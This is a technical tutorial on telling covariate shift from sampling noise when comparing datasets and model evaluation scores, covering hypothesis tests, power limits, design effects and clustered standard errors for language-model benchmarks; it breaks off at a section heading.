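# Telling covariate shift from sampling noise when the data-generating process is unknown

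## Two explanations for the same difference

Covariate shift is a change in a model's inputs, such as the photographs it must label or the questions it must answer, while the correct answer to any given input stays the same. Sampling noise is the difference that chance produces between two finite datasets from the same source. Either can make two datasets look different and make a model score lower on a new test than on an old one. To judge how robust a model is (how little its performance falls when its inputs or setting change), an analyst has to decide which of them caused a lower score. This is harder when the analyst does not know how the data were generated, as is usual for someone who downloads two public datasets and compares them.

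### The vocabulary

A *sample* is the finite set of cases that someone has collected. A commuter who times ten bus journeys has a sample of ten, and a developer who puts 100 questions to a language model has a sample of 100. The sample comes from a *distribution*, which is all the cases that could have turned up, together with how often each kind turns up in the long run. For the commuter, that means every journey on the route, fast or slow. The distribution of test questions is harder to picture because nobody has a collection of all the questions that people might have written. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) handles this by assuming that the questions in a test are drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population". The score on the test then estimates the score on that population. The quality of the estimate depends on how closely this assumption matches the way people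 actually collected the questions.

That way of collecting is part of the *data-generating process*, the full account of how the data came about: what someone drew, from where, in what groups, and what they selected or discarded. The commuter's account might include that she timed only Mondays and left out the day the bus broke down. *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. It had blood from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it asked students on a university campus to donate blood as the healthy comparison group. This recruitment method revealed that a classifier could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet and exercise, but would be of little use on real patients.

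Let X be the input and Y the correct answer. Their joint distribution splits into two factors, P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X), where P(X) describes how often each input occurs and P(Y | X) describes which answer goes with it. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) describes distribution shifts in general as the replacement of one such factor while the others stay fixed. Under *covariate shift*, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not. For example, November has more rainy days than July, so the commuter's average journey gets longer, although a journey in the rain takes the same time as before. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to classify cats and dogs from photographs and then has to label cartoons, in which a cat is still labeled a cat. The photographs are the *source*, the data used to build or first test the model, and the cartoons are the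 *target*, the new data on which it will be evaluated.

Under *conditional shift*, P(Y | X) changes. For example, once roadworks start, the same weather goes with a longer journey. Zhang and colleagues cite the names of soft drinks, which vary so much across the United States that a translation system would need to give different outputs for the same input in different places. They call this concept shift, as many authors do. In *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*, Lemberger and Panico (2020) complain that the vocabulary is unsettled. Definitions also differ in substance. Lemberger and Panico limit covariate shift to cases where the two input distributions are different "but known", a condition that someone with two downloaded datasets cannot meet.

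*Sampling noise* can produce a difference even when the underlying distribution hasn't changed. The commuter's average may be 31 minutes over ten journeys in early June and 34 over ten in late June, on the same route with the same traffic. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of this year's exam and last year's. Even if both draw their questions from the same distribution, one may be easier by chance. Wang calls this data noise. Language models add prediction noise, because the same model can answer the same question differently on different runs. The total variance is the sum of the two.

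The distinction matters in practice because rerunning a model on the same questions, a common check, detects only prediction noise. A developer who runs a model five times on the same 100 questions and gets scores of 90, 91, 90, 89 and 90 learns that its answers are stable, but not how much the score would change with another 100 questions.

### How a hypothesis test works

A *two-sample test* is a hypothesis test that measures how well the data fit the *null hypothesis* that both samples come from the same distribution and differ only by chance. The analyst picks a measure of how far apart the samples are, such as the difference between their averages. She then calculates the *p-value*, which is how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true.

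*Advanced Tutorial* (Li, Berisha and Dasarathy, 2025) describes the permutation test as a calculation over all rearrangements of the pooled observations. With six observations, it is short enough to do by hand. Suppose three questions from an old test are 10, 12 and 17 words long, and three from a new test are 15, 20 and 22. The averages are 13 and 19, a difference of 6 words. If all six questions came independently from one distribution, the labels "old" and "new" would be arbitrary, and all ten ways of dividing the questions into two groups of three would be equally likely.

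| One group | Other group | Difference between averages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 12, 15 | 17, 20, 22 | 7.3 |
| 10, 12, 17 | 15, 20, 22 | 6.0 (the actual data) |
| 10, 12, 20 | 15, 17, 22 | 4.0 |
| 10, 15, 17 | 12, 20, 22 | 4.0 |
| 10, 12, 22 | 15, 17, 20 | 2.7 |
| 10, 20, 22 | 12, 15, 17 | 2.7 |
| 10, 15, 20 | 12, 17, 22 | 2.0 |
| 10, 15, 22 | 12, 17, 20 | 0.7 |
| 10, 17, 20 | 12, 15, 22 | 0.7 |
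| 10, 17, 22 | 12, 15, 20 | 0.7 |

Two of the ten divisions give a difference of 6 or more, so the p-value is 0.2. A difference this large would occur by chance one time in five, so the analyst has little reason to think the new questions come from a different source.

Most analysts fix a cut-off in advance, usually 0.05, and call a result significant if the p-value is at or below it. Two errors are then possible. A *false alarm* (Type I error) is a significant result when the null hypothesis is true. With a valid test and a cut-off of 0.05, false alarms occur in at most 5% of the cases where nothing has changed. A *missed difference* (Type II error) is a non-significant result when the distributions do differ. *Power* is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size. The six-number example has no power at the usual cut-off, because even if every new question had been longer than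 every old one, the p-value would have been one in ten, the lowest possible with six numbers. More data would help, but there are limits on what any test can detect, however large the samples.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a p-value measures how well the data fit all the assumptions used to calculate it, including the null hypothesis. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, although many readers interpret it that way. A small p-value also does not show which assumption failed. If the three new questions had all been variants of a single template, the six numbers would not have been independent draws, and it would have been wrong to treat the ten divisions as equally likely.

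### Ninety against eighty-four

A model gets 90 of 100 questions right on an old test and 84 of 100 on a new one. The lower score could reflect a real change or just sampling noise.

The *standard error* of a score is the typical distance between the score on a sample and the score on the whole population of questions. For right-or-wrong questions, Miller gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. The old test has a standard error of √(0.90 × 0.10/100), or 3.0 points, and the new one √(0.84 × 0.16/100), or 3.7 points. The two tests contain different questions, so the errors are independent and combine as √(3.0² + 3.7²), which is 4.7 points. The gap of 6 points is therefore about 1.3 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in five.

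With 1,000 questions in each test and the same percentages, the combined standard error falls to 1.5 points and the gap becomes 4.0 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 comparisons. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. Zhang and colleagues calculate that estimating an error rate to within one point, with 95% confidence, can take 10,000 examples.

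The smaller comparison is too imprecise to show whether the model held up. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a rise of about 3 points to a fall of about 15, and a 15-point fall would be serious in most uses. If the true fall is exactly 6 points, a comparison of this size, with 100 questions in each test, has only about 25% power, so it would miss the fall three times in four. Raising the power to 80% takes roughly 490 questions in each test. In Miller's worked example, where two models answer the same questions and the gap to detect is 3 points, the figure is 969.

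Trained people often misread non-significant results. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals interpret statistical results. In work with Australian university students, 39% took a non-significant result to mean "no effect", compared with 13% when they saw confidence intervals instead. An interval from +3 to −15 is worth printing because readers are less likely to mistake it for "no change".

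### What is left when chance is out

Suppose each test had 1,000 independent questions and sampling noise were no longer a believable explanation. The model might still be sound. Three explanations remain, and each can produce the same 6-point difference. Suppose 80% of the old questions are easy and 20% are hard, and the model gets 95% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones right. Its score is 76 + 14 = 90.

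The new test may have a larger share of hard questions. If only 56% of its questions are easy and 44% are hard, a model that is as good as before on each kind scores 84.

Alternatively, the relation between input and answer may have changed. The mix of questions is the same, but a tax threshold has moved, which changes the correct answer to 6 in every 100 questions. The model used to get these 6 right, but it still gives the old answers, so it scores 84.

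The model may instead make more mistakes when questions change in ways that don't affect the answers. In this case, the new test has the same mix of easy and hard questions, but the questions are reworded or the people in them have different names. Accuracy drops to 89% on the easy questions and 64% on the hard ones, and the score is again 84.

Harmless rewording and harder questions are both formally covariate shift, since each changes P(X) but not P(Y | X). Telling them apart requires a judgement about the task, namely whether a competent solver would also find the new questions harder, and the definition of covariate shift doesn't settle that. Whether the effect of formatting counts as noise also depends on how the tester assigned formats. Wang lists prompt formatting among the sources of prediction noise, which is reasonable if the format varies at random from question to question. If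 the whole old test uses one format and the whole new test another, the same sensitivity to format produces a steady gap that adding questions will not remove.

The remedies also differ. If the questions are harder, separate scores for easy and hard cases may be enough. If the answers have changed, the model needs newer training data, and if it fails when a character is renamed, it may be unfit for the job. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about models already in use. The same shift in the inputs can come from a real change in the population or from a fault in the software that prepares the data, and detecting the shift does not show how it affects the model. If the cause is a fault, the remedy is to repair the software.

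When each test has 100 questions, a tester who attributes every non-significant fall in score to chance will pass most models whose true accuracy has fallen by 6 points. But treating every 6-point fall in score as fragility will fail some sound models, because a model with a true accuracy of 90% on both tests will score at least 6 points lower on the new one about one time in ten by chance alone. Published comparisons suggest that differences within the range of noise are common. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing language models, re-analyses one public comparison and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks are not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

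Error bars help only if they are the right size. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. If they were 50% too small, the gap between scores of 90 and 84 on 100 questions would look like 2.5 standard errors instead of 1.3, and an analyst using the usual cut-off would report a change.

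## Why two samples alone cannot settle the question

At the sample sizes most people have, some very large changes in the inputs cannot be detected by any test. Collecting more inputs from each source therefore may not reveal a change, even though a larger test set narrows the error bar around a score. A small invented example proves that such changes exist.

### A million kinds of input

Suppose the old source produces 1,000,000 kinds of input equally often, where a kind might be a particular combination of topic, length, wording and difficulty. The new source may be identical, or it may produce only a random half of those kinds, again equally often. The second case would be a large covariate shift, because the mix of inputs changes while the correct answers stay the same. The analyst has 100 inputs from each source and can see which kind each one is.

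Her 200 inputs form 19,900 pairs. If nothing has changed, each pair has a one-in-a-million chance of matching, so the chance that any kind appears twice is about 2%. If half the kinds have vanished, two new inputs are twice as likely to match as before, and the chance of any repeat rises to about 2.5%. When there is no repeat, she has 200 different kinds. Because the vanished half was random, every list of 200 different kinds is then as likely as every other, whether or not the shift happened, so no test can use the list to tell the two cases apart.

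The shift can therefore raise any test's probability of reporting a change by at most about 2.5 percentage points. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has at most about 7.5% power. The true limit is lower because the shift makes only repeats within the new sample more common, raising the chance of one from about 0.5% to 1%.

These figures are averages over all the halves that could have vanished. A test that happened to check the half that did vanish would do much better, but the analyst has no way to know which half to check.

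### One fact about the process

If she knows which half of the kinds might disappear, she can test for the shift with a few new inputs and no old sample. For example, half of the kinds might be long questions, and the new website may have a length limit that excludes them. She draws ten new inputs. If nothing has changed, the chance that all ten are short is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If the shift has happened, all ten are always short. A rule that reports a change when all ten are short therefore has a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% and never misses the shift. At the usual cut-off of 0.05, five new inputs would be enough.

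Her knowledge can be much vaguer than this. Suppose the kinds are combinations of 20 yes-or-no features, so there are 2²⁰, or roughly a million, kinds. She knows only that a change would have removed one value of one feature, which leaves 40 halves that might have survived. If nothing has changed, the chance that all ten new inputs fall in the same one of these halves is no more than 40/1,024, or 3.9%, so ten inputs are still enough at the usual cut-off. Even with a million candidate halves, 25 inputs would be enough. Without any such knowledge, every way of choosing 500,000 kinds from a million is a candidate. There are about 2 to the power of 999,990 of them, and 100 inputs are too few to narrow these down.

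She therefore needs to know how the source could have changed, but she doesn't need a full account of the data-generating process. Knowing the old source perfectly, without knowing how it could have changed, helps much less. *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (2016) gives a lower bound on the number of draws needed to check whether a source produces n kinds equally often. That number must grow at least as fast as √n, which is about 1,000 for a million kinds. The argument is again the birthday paradox. In the example, 5,000 new inputs would contain about 12 matching pairs if nothing had changed and about 25 if half the kinds had vanished, a difference that a test could usually detect.

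A test needs more draws if both distributions are unknown. In *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013) prove that the number of draws needed to catch every difference of this size grows as n^(2/3), where n is the number of kinds. For a million kinds, that is about 10,000 draws.

| What the analyst knows beforehand | Inputs needed |
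| --- | --- |
| Nothing about either source | On the order of 10,000 from each |
| The old source produces all kinds equally often | On the order of 1,000 from the new one |
| A change would remove one value of one of 20 features | 10 from the new one |
| Exactly which half might vanish | 5 from the new one |

The upper two rows leave out constant factors, and the lower two use the 0.05 cut-off.

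*Kernel-Based Tests for Likelihood-Free Hypothesis Testing* (Gerber, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studies cases between these extremes. When the analyst knows both candidate distributions exactly, the number of new observations she needs grows roughly as log(1/α)/ε², where α is the error rate she will accept and ε is the distance between the candidates. This number does not depend on how many kinds there are. When she can only simulate the candidates, as physicists do when they search for a new particle, she needs many more simulated cases, but real observations can replace some of them. The paper confirms this trade-off on data from the search for the Higgs boson and on photographs mixed with AI-generated images.

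### What a test can guarantee at a fixed sample size

*A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) presents a popular test based on the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two samples computed from the similarity of pairs of inputs. It also states that no two-sample test, including this one, can guarantee a low rate of missed differences at a fixed sample size without prior assumptions about how the two distributions differ.

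The paper's example resembles the one with a million kinds. The new source picks at random from a pool of m² inputs drawn from the original source, which can be any source. A sample of m inputs from the new source often contains no repeats, and such a sample is just what the original source would have produced. With m = 100, the pool holds 10,000 inputs and the chance of no repeats is about 61%. (The paper gives a lower bound of 0.63, but its formula falls towards 0.61 as m grows. The difference doesn't affect the argument.) A larger pool makes detection harder. With a million inputs in the pool, the chance of no repeats among 100 draws is 99.5%.

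Gretton and colleagues derive thresholds that keep the false-alarm rate below a chosen level at any sample size and for any distribution. They can do this because a false alarm can only happen when the two distributions are identical. A similar limit on missed differences would have to cover every way the distributions could differ, including cases where they are almost identical.

If the draws are independent, a significant result is evidence of some difference between the two distributions, but a non-significant result means little until the analyst states which differences the test would probably have detected.

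### Janssen's theorem

A similar limit holds when the million unrelated kinds are replaced by a more realistic input, a single measurement such as length, brightness or age whose values can be put in order. *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests* (Janssen, 2000) proves this for tests that compare one sample with a fully known distribution, which is easier than comparing two samples. Janssen also notes that the large-sample theory of two-sample tests leads to the same mathematical model.

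The theorem is about *directions*, the patterns in which a distribution can depart from the null hypothesis. For example, long questions may become more common and short ones rarer. Very short and very long questions may both become more common while medium ones become rarer. Or the change may alternate between narrow bands of length, with more questions of 10 to 12 words, fewer of 13 to 15, more of 16 to 18, and so on. Directions are orthogonal if their patterns are uncorrelated. There are infinitely many orthogonal directions because the bands can always be made narrower.

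Janssen shows that any test has power well above its false-alarm rate in only a finite number of the directions in which two distributions can differ. In all other directions, for differences up to a given size, the test detects a change hardly more often than it would by chance. The choice of test fixes the favorable directions before anyone looks at the data.

The size of the limit comes from an inequality. Let α be the false-alarm rate and let K be the largest difference under consideration, measured relative to sampling noise. Call the amount by which the power in a direction exceeds α the excess power. Then, over any set of orthogonal directions,

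sum of (excess power)² ≤ α(1 − α)(e^(K²) − 1).

In the proof, the test's result is a yes-or-no variable. It is "yes" with probability α if the null hypothesis is true, so its variance is α(1 − α). The excess power in each direction equals the covariance between this result and a variable that measures how closely the data follow that direction's pattern. The variables for different directions are independent, and a single yes-or-no result cannot correlate strongly with many independent variables at once.

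With α = 0.05 and K = 2, the right-hand side is about 2.55. A test built for one specific difference of this size would detect it 64% of the time. When a general test reaches 50% power in a direction, its power there exceeds α by 0.45, which uses 0.45², or about 0.20, of the 2.55 total. It can therefore reach 50% power in at most 12 orthogonal directions. Larger samples make smaller differences detectable, but the limit is still 12 for differences of the same size relative to the noise.

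Janssen's example is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It has some power in every direction but is most sensitive, roughly speaking, to a change in the median. Tests that use the data to select a direction are subject to the same inequality. Janssen advises statisticians to find out which alternatives the tests in their software detect best, and to choose a test based on what they know about the experiment.

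Some common procedures have no power against certain changes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) discusses monitoring systems that test each input feature separately. Suppose half the questions in an old set are long and half are about money, with no connection between the two. In the new set, every long question is about money and every short one is about something else. Each feature has the same distribution as before, so separate tests will not find the change, however many questions there are. A test of feature combinations could find it, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and according to the paper such tests can produce false positives.

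### More measurements, less power

For several years, many researchers believed that tests based on the maximum mean discrepancy, or on distances between pairs of inputs, worked well regardless of how many measurements each input had. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) traces part of this belief to how simulations were designed.

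Suppose one source produces normally distributed measurements with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other source has a different mean. A researcher studying the effect of dimension (the number of measurements) must decide how the difference changes as she adds measurements. She could shift the mean of one measurement by 1 and leave the rest alone, or shift the mean of every measurement by 1. If she shifts every mean, each new measurement adds evidence, and the problem gets easier as the dimension rises. Gretton and colleagues shifted every measurement in one of their simulations, and power fell only slowly as the dimension rose. In another paper led by Gretton, the simulations shifted a single measurement, and power fell fast.

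Reddi and colleagues propose *fair alternatives*, for which the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions stays constant as the dimension rises. This divergence is the average strength of the evidence one draw provides for the distribution it came from over the other. In the normal example, it is half the squared distance between the means. Shifting one measurement by 1 gives a divergence of 0.5 in any dimension, whereas shifting every measurement by 1 gives 0.5 with one measurement and 50 with a hundred.

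They then ran simulations with fair alternatives. One compared two normal distributions that differed in the mean of a single measurement. Another used Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails, and a third gave one measurement a variance of 4 instead of 1. In all three, power fell as the number of measurements grew, for every test setting they tried. The test estimated the discrepancy as accurately as before, but the true discrepancy shrank towards zero, at best in inverse proportion to the number of measurements, so it became harder to distinguish from noise.

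A year later, Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, derived a formula for the power of these tests when the distributions differ only in their means. For uncorrelated measurements with equal variances, the power is approximately

Φ(−z·√(d/(d + nΨ²)) + Ψ²/√(8d/n² + 8Ψ²/n)).

Here d is the number of measurements, n is the number of inputs from each source, and Ψ is the distance between the means in standard deviations. Φ converts a standard normal value into a probability, and z is 1.645 for a cut-off of 0.05. The table applies the formula to a distance of one standard deviation. The formula is an approximation for large d, so the top row is the least exact.

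| Measurements per input | Power with 50 inputs from each source | Inputs from each source for 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 95% | about 30 |
| 100 | 54% | about 80 |
| 1,000 | 14% | about 230 |
| 10,000 | 7% | about 710 |

Software often represents a text or an image by hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the lower rows are realistic. Ramdas and colleagues prove that, in this setting, no other test can guarantee more power than these if the mean could have shifted in any direction. But an analyst who knows which measurement might have shifted can ignore the others and compare its average in the two samples. With 50 inputs from each source, this comparison has more than 99% power whether there are 10 measurements or 10,000.

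In *Remember the Curse of Dimensionality*, Arias-Castro, Pelletier and Saligrama (2016) study how small a difference of any shape, not just a simple change in the mean, a test can reliably detect. They assume only that the distributions have some degree of smoothness s, roughly the number of times their density curves can be differentiated. With m inputs from each source and d measurements per input, the smallest detectable difference shrinks as m^(−2s/(4s + d)), and no test improves on that rate. For s = 1, halving the detectable difference takes about six times as many inputs with one measurement, 128 times as many with 10, and more than 10¹⁵ times as many with 100.

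### Large samples and structured shifts

Many general-purpose tests are *consistent*, meaning that their power against any fixed difference approaches 100% as the samples grow. This doesn't contradict the results above. With ten million new inputs, each surviving kind in the first example would appear about 20 times and the vanished kinds not at all.

But an analyst can't work out from consistency alone how many inputs are enough. *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series* (2019) distinguishes it from *uniform* consistency, which requires a single sample size to keep the error rates low for all the distributions under consideration. The paper proves that no test of a hypothesis against everything outside it has this property, and notes that this is easy to see even for independent draws. At any sample size, there are differences that the test will probably miss,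 and the analyst has one sample size and an unknown difference. Arias-Castro and colleagues also question the idea of a difference that stays fixed while the samples grow.

A better reply is that real shifts are often large and structured. A new camera darkens every photograph, and a clinic that opens near a retirement home sees older patients. These changes affect averages that almost any reasonable analyst would check, so in terms of the first example, they belong to a short list of candidates.

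The mathematics supports this reply when the structure exists. With 10 measurements, halving the detectable difference takes about six times as many inputs if the distributions have smoothness 10, compared with 128 times as many if they have smoothness 1. Closely related measurements can bring a similar gain. If two underlying quantities determine a thousand measurements, and both sources obey the same relation, Arias-Castro and colleagues show that the dimension in the formula is 2 instead of 1,000. They also give a test that adapts to unknown smoothness and unknown underlying dimension with little loss of power. The analyst can therefore use the structure without describing it precisely, as long as she is right that it exists.

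She can also restrict the question to shifts that would harm her model. A model that answers correctly on 900,000 of the million kinds will score very close to 90% on almost any random half of them, so the undetectable shift in the example would hardly ever affect its average accuracy. The worst possible half leaves out 500,000 kinds that the model gets right, which lowers accuracy to 80%. If the analyst has correct answers for both samples, she can test for such a drop by comparing the model's scores, and about 200 questions from each source give 80% power to detect a fall from 90% to 80%. This test only checks average accuracy, so it could miss a model that fails on a small group of users.

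A classifier can help detect harmful shift even when the correct answers for new inputs are missing. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) describes Detectron, a method by Ginsberg and colleagues that checks how easily other classifiers can be made to disagree with the original on the new inputs. Disagreement is hard to produce where the original classifier generalizes well, so easy disagreement suggests a harmful shift. According to the paper, Detectron performs best with fewer than 100 inputs, where general-purpose tests are weakest.

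Comparing two samples works least well when a change follows no simple feature of the inputs. Suppose a developer deletes every test question that also appears in a model's training data. The deleted questions may be scattered across all topics, lengths and levels of difficulty, so a comparison of the old and new tests may find nothing. But if the developer has a list of the deleted questions, and they make up half of the old test, ten questions drawn at random from the new version are enough to check whether the deletion took place.

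## First step: establish how the data were drawn

A list of deleted questions is one piece of the data-generating process. Before running any test, the analyst should collect as much of the rest as she can, from documentation, from code, or by asking the people who made the data. Four questions cover most of it:

- What did someone draw independently? This is the *sampling unit*, such as a hospital, a user or a passage of text.
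- Which records came in groups, like patients from one hospital or questions about one passage?
- What did someone filter out, and at what stage?
- Which population is the verdict about? "This hospital" and "hospitals in general" need different error bars.

How much an analyst can conclude depends on how much she knows about how the data were drawn. In a randomized experiment she knows nearly everything that matters, but with a downloaded benchmark she may know only which test questions belong together.

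### Random assignment

A randomized trial assigns patients to treatment or control at random. Both groups come from one pool of patients, so any difference between them before treatment is due to chance, whatever its p-value. If a trial compares 20 characteristics at the 0.05 cut-off, about one will differ significantly on average. Such a difference can still distort the result, for example if one group is older and older patients recover more slowly, so a statistician may adjust for it. But it isn't evidence that the groups came from different sources.

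Random assignment also guarantees that every division of the data is equally likely, which is otherwise an assumption of the permutation test. In the earlier example with six questions, the ten divisions were equally likely only if the questions were independent draws from one distribution. If a tester had shuffled the questions and dealt three to each test, the ten divisions would have been equally likely even if some questions were variants of a single template.

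A test can check whether random assignment was carried out correctly. Suppose a website assigns 50,000 users evenly at random to two versions of a page, and its records show 25,600 users in one group and 24,400 in the other. The standard deviation of the number in one group is √(50,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 112 users, so a surplus of 600 is 5.4 standard deviations. Chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in ten million experiments, so a fault is far more likely. For example, the second version may crash on old phones before it records the visit. The users left in that group would then have newer phones than the others, which would distort any comparison of the two pages.

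A split of 51.2% to 48.8% looks harmless, and the analyst can recognize the fault only because she knows the intended split. If she had downloaded the two groups without knowing where they came from, she could not have told from their sizes, 25,600 and 24,400, that anything was wrong.

Even in a randomized experiment, the analyst has to decide which population the conclusion is about. *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2ᴷ audit experiments with binary response* (2025) discusses an experiment on racial discrimination in access to justice with 96 lawyers. A conclusion about only these 96 does not depend on any assumed process behind their responses, but a conclusion about all lawyers in California requires assuming that the 96 were randomly selected from that population. The estimate is the same in both cases, but its sampling variance is different.

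### Records in groups

Most datasets involve no random assignment, but the analyst often knows which records belong together. Patients at one hospital tend to resemble each other because they live in the same area and see the same doctors, so 2,000 patients from ten hospitals provide less information about patients in general than 2,000 patients from 2,000 hospitals. The *design effect* measures this loss of information.

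Suppose each record has variance σ², two records from the same group have correlation r, and records from different groups are unrelated. The sum of the m records in one group then has variance

mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ² · [1 + (m − 1)r].

The first term is the variance that independent records would give. The second adds a covariance of rσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs in the group. With k groups, the average over all km records has variance

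σ²/(km) · [1 + (m − 1)r].

The mean of km independent records would have variance σ²/(km), so grouping multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, the *design effect*. Dividing the number of records by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent records that would give the same precision.

Suppose ten hospitals contribute 200 patients each and r = 0.05, meaning that differences between hospitals account for 5% of the variation among patients. Even this small correlation gives a design effect of 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95, so the 2,000 patients give about as much information as 183 independent ones. An error bar calculated as if all the patients were independent is too narrow by a factor of 3.3.

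| Hospitals | Patients in each | Total patients | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 183 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 198 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 336 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 1,379 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Sampling more hospitals helps a great deal, but sampling more patients from the same ten hardly helps, because the effective sample size stays below k/r (200 here) however many patients there are.

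This kind of extra variance can also exist where nobody recorded groups. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2023) name unobserved sampling bias and batch effects among its causes in *Distributionally Robust and Generalizable Inference*.

### One new hospital against ten old ones

The choice of sampling unit can change whether an analyst finds covariate shift. Suppose a model was built with data from ten hospitals, and an eleventh wants to use it. The analyst checks for covariate shift by comparing the eleventh hospital's patients with patients from the original ten.

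If hospitals are the unit, the analyst has eleven observations, ten old and one new. If the new hospital comes from the same source as the others, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the most unusual. The lowest p-value a permutation test can give is therefore 1/11, or 0.09, which misses the 0.05 cut-off however many patients each hospital has. With 19 old hospitals, the lowest possible p-value would be 1/20, which just reaches the cut-off. Adding a second new hospital to the original eleven would lower it to 1/66, because there are 66 ways to pick two hospitals out of twelve. The analyst could also get a lower p-value from the original eleven by assuming that hospital averages follow a normal distribution. But the p-value would depend on how well that assumption holds for extreme values, and ten hospitals are too few to check this.

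If the analyst treats patients as the unit, she is likely to get a significant result even when the eleventh hospital is ordinary. Suppose she compares average age, r is again 0.05, and both the hospital averages and the ages within each hospital are normally distributed. A test that treats patients as independent will find a significant difference about 56% of the time with 200 patients per hospital, and about 95% of the time with 20,000. If she tests five unrelated characteristics with 200 patients per hospital, she will find at least one significant difference about 95% of the time, even with a stricter cut-off of 0.01 for each.

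Both results can be correct. The new hospital's patients have a different age distribution from the old patients, so the patient population has shifted, even though the hospital is only another draw from the same population of hospitals. Which level matters depends on the question. The director of the eleventh hospital wants to know whether the model works on her patients, and should test it on them. A regulator who wants to know whether it works in hospitals generally should treat variation between hospitals as sampling noise and the eleventh hospital as one more observation. The regulator would be raising a false alarm by taking the patient-level result as evidence that hospitals had changed.

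### Test questions as a sample

Tests of language models often have visible groups. Reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics benchmark, generates many versions of a question from one template. Miller extends the idea of an unseen super-population to such tests by assuming that the groups, and not the individual questions, are independent draws. The standard error then becomes a *clustered standard error*:

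SE²(clustered) = SE²(naive) + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

n is the number of questions, sᵢ is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. The naive standard error treats all questions as independent. If a model tends to get all the questions about a passage right or all of them wrong, most of the products are positive and the clustered standard error is larger than the naive one. If its successes within a passage are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the two standard errors are about the same. The tester needs to know which questions belong together, but doesn't need to know r in advance.

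Miller calculated both errors for Anthropic models on three public tests. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM has 250 math problems in ten languages. The last column divides the number of questions by the squared ratio of the two errors.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Naive error (points) | Clustered error (points) | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
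| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its effective sample size is far smaller. Correcting for clustering can also change a conclusion about shift. If a model scored 3 points lower on a second test of the same size and kind as MGSM, the gap would be 2.5 naive standard errors, which is significant at the usual cut-off, but only 1.3 clustered standard errors.

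Data can be grouped at several levels at once. The blog post *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025) quotes an example from Ted Sanders of OpenAI, in which a model answers each of 150 science questions, spread over three topics, ten times. The sample size could be 3, 150 or 1,500, depending on what the error bar is meant to cover. In the post, Gelman, a statistician, recommends rerunning models from different starting points, but says this gives only a rough lower bound on one kind of uncertainty. He thinks that going further requires an explicit or implicit model of how the data were collected.

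Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the effect of counting repeated answers as separate observations. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode, with five runs under each of two prompts, for a total of 495 answers per model and prompt. On about 80% of the problems, a model passed or failed all five times. The median correlation between answers to the same problem was 0.744, so the design effect was 1 + 4 × 0.744, or about 4, and the 495 answers carried about as much information as 125 independent ones. When Zhou and colleagues resampled whole problems instead of single answers, 12 of the 15 neighboring pairs in the ranking could not be told apart at the 95% level.

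Clustered standard errors, like most simple error bars, rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent draws are approximately normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that such error bars are adequate for benchmarks with thousands of examples but not for small, specialized ones, and advise against them below a few hundred data points. When questions come in groups, the number of groups should be large, not just the number of questions, so a test with 3,000 questions about 20 passages is still small for this purpose.

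### Nobody drew the questions at random

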